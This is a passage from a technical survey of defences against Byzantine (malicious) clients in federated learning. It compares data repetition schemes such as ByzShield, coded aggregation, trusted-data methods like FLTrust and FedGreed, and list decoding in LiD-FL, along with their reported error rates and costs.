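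This removes the aggregation error completely. It also preserves the data that the server assigned to attackers, because honest clients hold copies. But an operator who wants to tolerate $\hat f$ attackers needs $2\hat f+1$ copies of the data whether or not anyone attacks. With 16 clients and a tolerance of four, every client does nine times the work.

Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, in *ByzShield*, use fewer copies and accept that attackers will win some of the votes. Their method spreads the copies so that few clients share many pieces of data, then takes the median of the winning answers. In one arrangement, 15 clients process 25 pieces, with three copies of each, and any two clients have at most one piece in common. If the attackers hold the most damaging positions, they can corrupt the following shares of the gradients that the server aggregates:

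| Attackers among 15 | No repetition | Three copies, fixed groups of clients | Three copies, ByzShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 20% | 4% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 12% |
| 4 | 27% | 40% | 20% |
| 5 | 33% | 40% | 32% |
| 6 | 40% | 60% | 48% |
| 7 | 47% | 60% | 56% |

With fixed groups of three, two attackers in the same group control all of its votes. ByzShield makes this harder, but with six or more attackers, repetition does more harm than good because attackers outvote honest clients on data that both processed.

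On CIFAR-10, with 25 clients and five copies, ByzShield was at least 20% more accurate on average than the median alone under the "a little is enough" attack. With three attackers, a full training run took 10.8 hours with ByzShield and 3.1 hours with the median.

Copying data across clients can also help without a vote. In Li, Xiao and Skoglund (2025), *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks*, each client combines the gradients of all the pieces it holds into one message. The overlap in data makes honest clients' messages more alike, so a robust rule has less honest variation to discard. If every client holds all the data, honest messages are identical and the final error is zero.

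Li and colleagues tested this on a regression task with 1,000 data points and 100 clients, ten of them Byzantine. When each client held 40 points, four times its share without repetition, the training loss was almost the same as without an attack. An existing method that recovers the exact gradient needs 110 points per client, or 11 copies of each point. It can use fewer than $2f+1 = 21$ copies because the server does some of the computing itself. With 11 copies, at least one answer comes from an honest client, so any false answer causes a disagreement that the server can check.

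The theory applies only when data is repeated across clients much more than it was in the experiment. For the trimmed mean with 20% attackers, each client must hold more than about 62% of all the data, whereas clients in the experiment each held 4%. The server also has to know the fraction of attackers.

Repetition suits a company that rents computers to train on its own data, but rarely federated learning, where clients take part so that they don't have to share their data. Two hospitals, for example, can't check each other's gradients without sharing patient records. Karimireddy and colleagues rule out such schemes for federated learning for this reason.

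Copying records would not fully solve the problem even if the hospitals agreed to share them, because voting only guards against errors in computation. If a malicious hospital supplies false records, every honest client that receives them will compute the same misleading gradient.

### Trusted data at the server

All the defences described so far fail once half the clients are malicious, because the server can judge clients only by comparing them with one another. A small set of trusted examples gives the server an independent reference.

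*LiD-FL* describes one such method, FLTrust (2021). The server trains on its own trusted examples and weights each client's update by the cosine of the angle between that update and the server's. An update at 60 degrees gets half the weight of one that points the same way, and an update at a right angle gets none. FedGreed (2025) instead ranks the clients' models by their loss on the trusted examples and combines the best ones. Both methods judge clients by the trusted examples rather than by the other clients, so either can work with a malicious majority.

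The trusted examples have to represent the honest clients. If they contain no cases of a rare disease, the updates of the hospitals that treat it may point in a direction that the server treats as irrelevant. The server then discards the same unusual clients that trimming would. FUSE, which also uses trusted examples, still rejected some updates from honest clients with high losses. Representative examples can also be hard to obtain when privacy is the reason for using federated learning.

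Gaucher and colleagues use trusted data to reduce communication rather than the final error. In each round, their server minimizes the loss on its own data plus a correction based on the robust aggregate of the clients' gradients. The number of rounds depends on how much the curvature of the server's loss differs from that of the clients' average loss. If all the data come from one distribution, the method can cut the number of rounds by a factor of up to about $\sqrt{s}$, or 100 when each client holds 10,000 points.

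The remaining error is still of order $\frac{f}{n-2f}\cdot\frac{G^2}{\mu}$, the same as without trusted data. The server gets information about how the clients' data differ from its own only from the correction, which still passes through a robust rule. Gaucher and colleagues also give an accelerated version that needs even fewer rounds when clients differ a lot, but it tolerates fewer malicious clients.

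### Several candidate models

Without trusted data, a server can't identify the right model when most clients are malicious. Suppose 28 of 35 clients are attackers. They can split into four groups of seven, and each group can behave like honest clients with its own invented data. The server then has five groups of equal size and no way to tell which one is honest.

It can still keep one model for each possibility. If at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the clients are honest, a list of $\lfloor 1/\gamma \rfloor$ models can be enough to include a good one. That means two models for 60% attackers and five for 80%. This approach is called list decoding, and LiD-FL applies it to federated learning as follows:

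1. The server picks one model from its list at random and sends it to one random client.
2. The client trains the model and returns it, and the server adds the result to the list.
3. All clients vote for one model. Honest clients choose the one with the lowest loss on their own validation data.
4. The server removes the model with the fewest votes.

When 60% of the clients are attackers, each vote has three candidates, so the least popular one gets at most a third of the votes. If all the honest clients vote for the same model, it gets at least 40% and survives, whatever the attackers do.

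The last step assumes that honest clients agree on which model is best. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that all clients draw their data from the same distribution. If half the honest clients preferred one model and half preferred another, each model would get only 20% of the votes, and the attackers could remove either. The server also has to know a lower limit on the share of clients that are honest, much as it has to choose $\hat f$ for a trimmed mean.

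Training is slow because a round is sure to make progress only if the server picks both the best model and an honest client. The chance of picking both is at least $\gamma/q$ for a list of $q$ models, which is one in five with 60% attackers and one in 25 with 80%. The method also never averages across clients, so it loses the main statistical benefit of having many of them. For strongly convex losses, the batch-noise term in the error bound is proportional to $q\sigma^2/\gamma$, so it is five times as large with 80% attackers as with 60%.

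Liu and colleagues tested LiD-FL on FEMNIST with 35 clients, 60% of them Byzantine, and similar data on every client. With a convolutional network, the best model on LiD-FL's list reached at least 71% accuracy under each of six attacks. The plain average, two medians and a rule that limits the length of updates each fell to 1% or less under at least one attack. Against random noise, however, the length limit reached 78%, seven points more than LiD-FL.

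Someone still has to choose a model from the list. A client can test the models on its own data and keep the one that works best. A company that wants to release one model to the public can't rely on a vote among clients, because most of them may be malicious, so it would need some trusted data after all.
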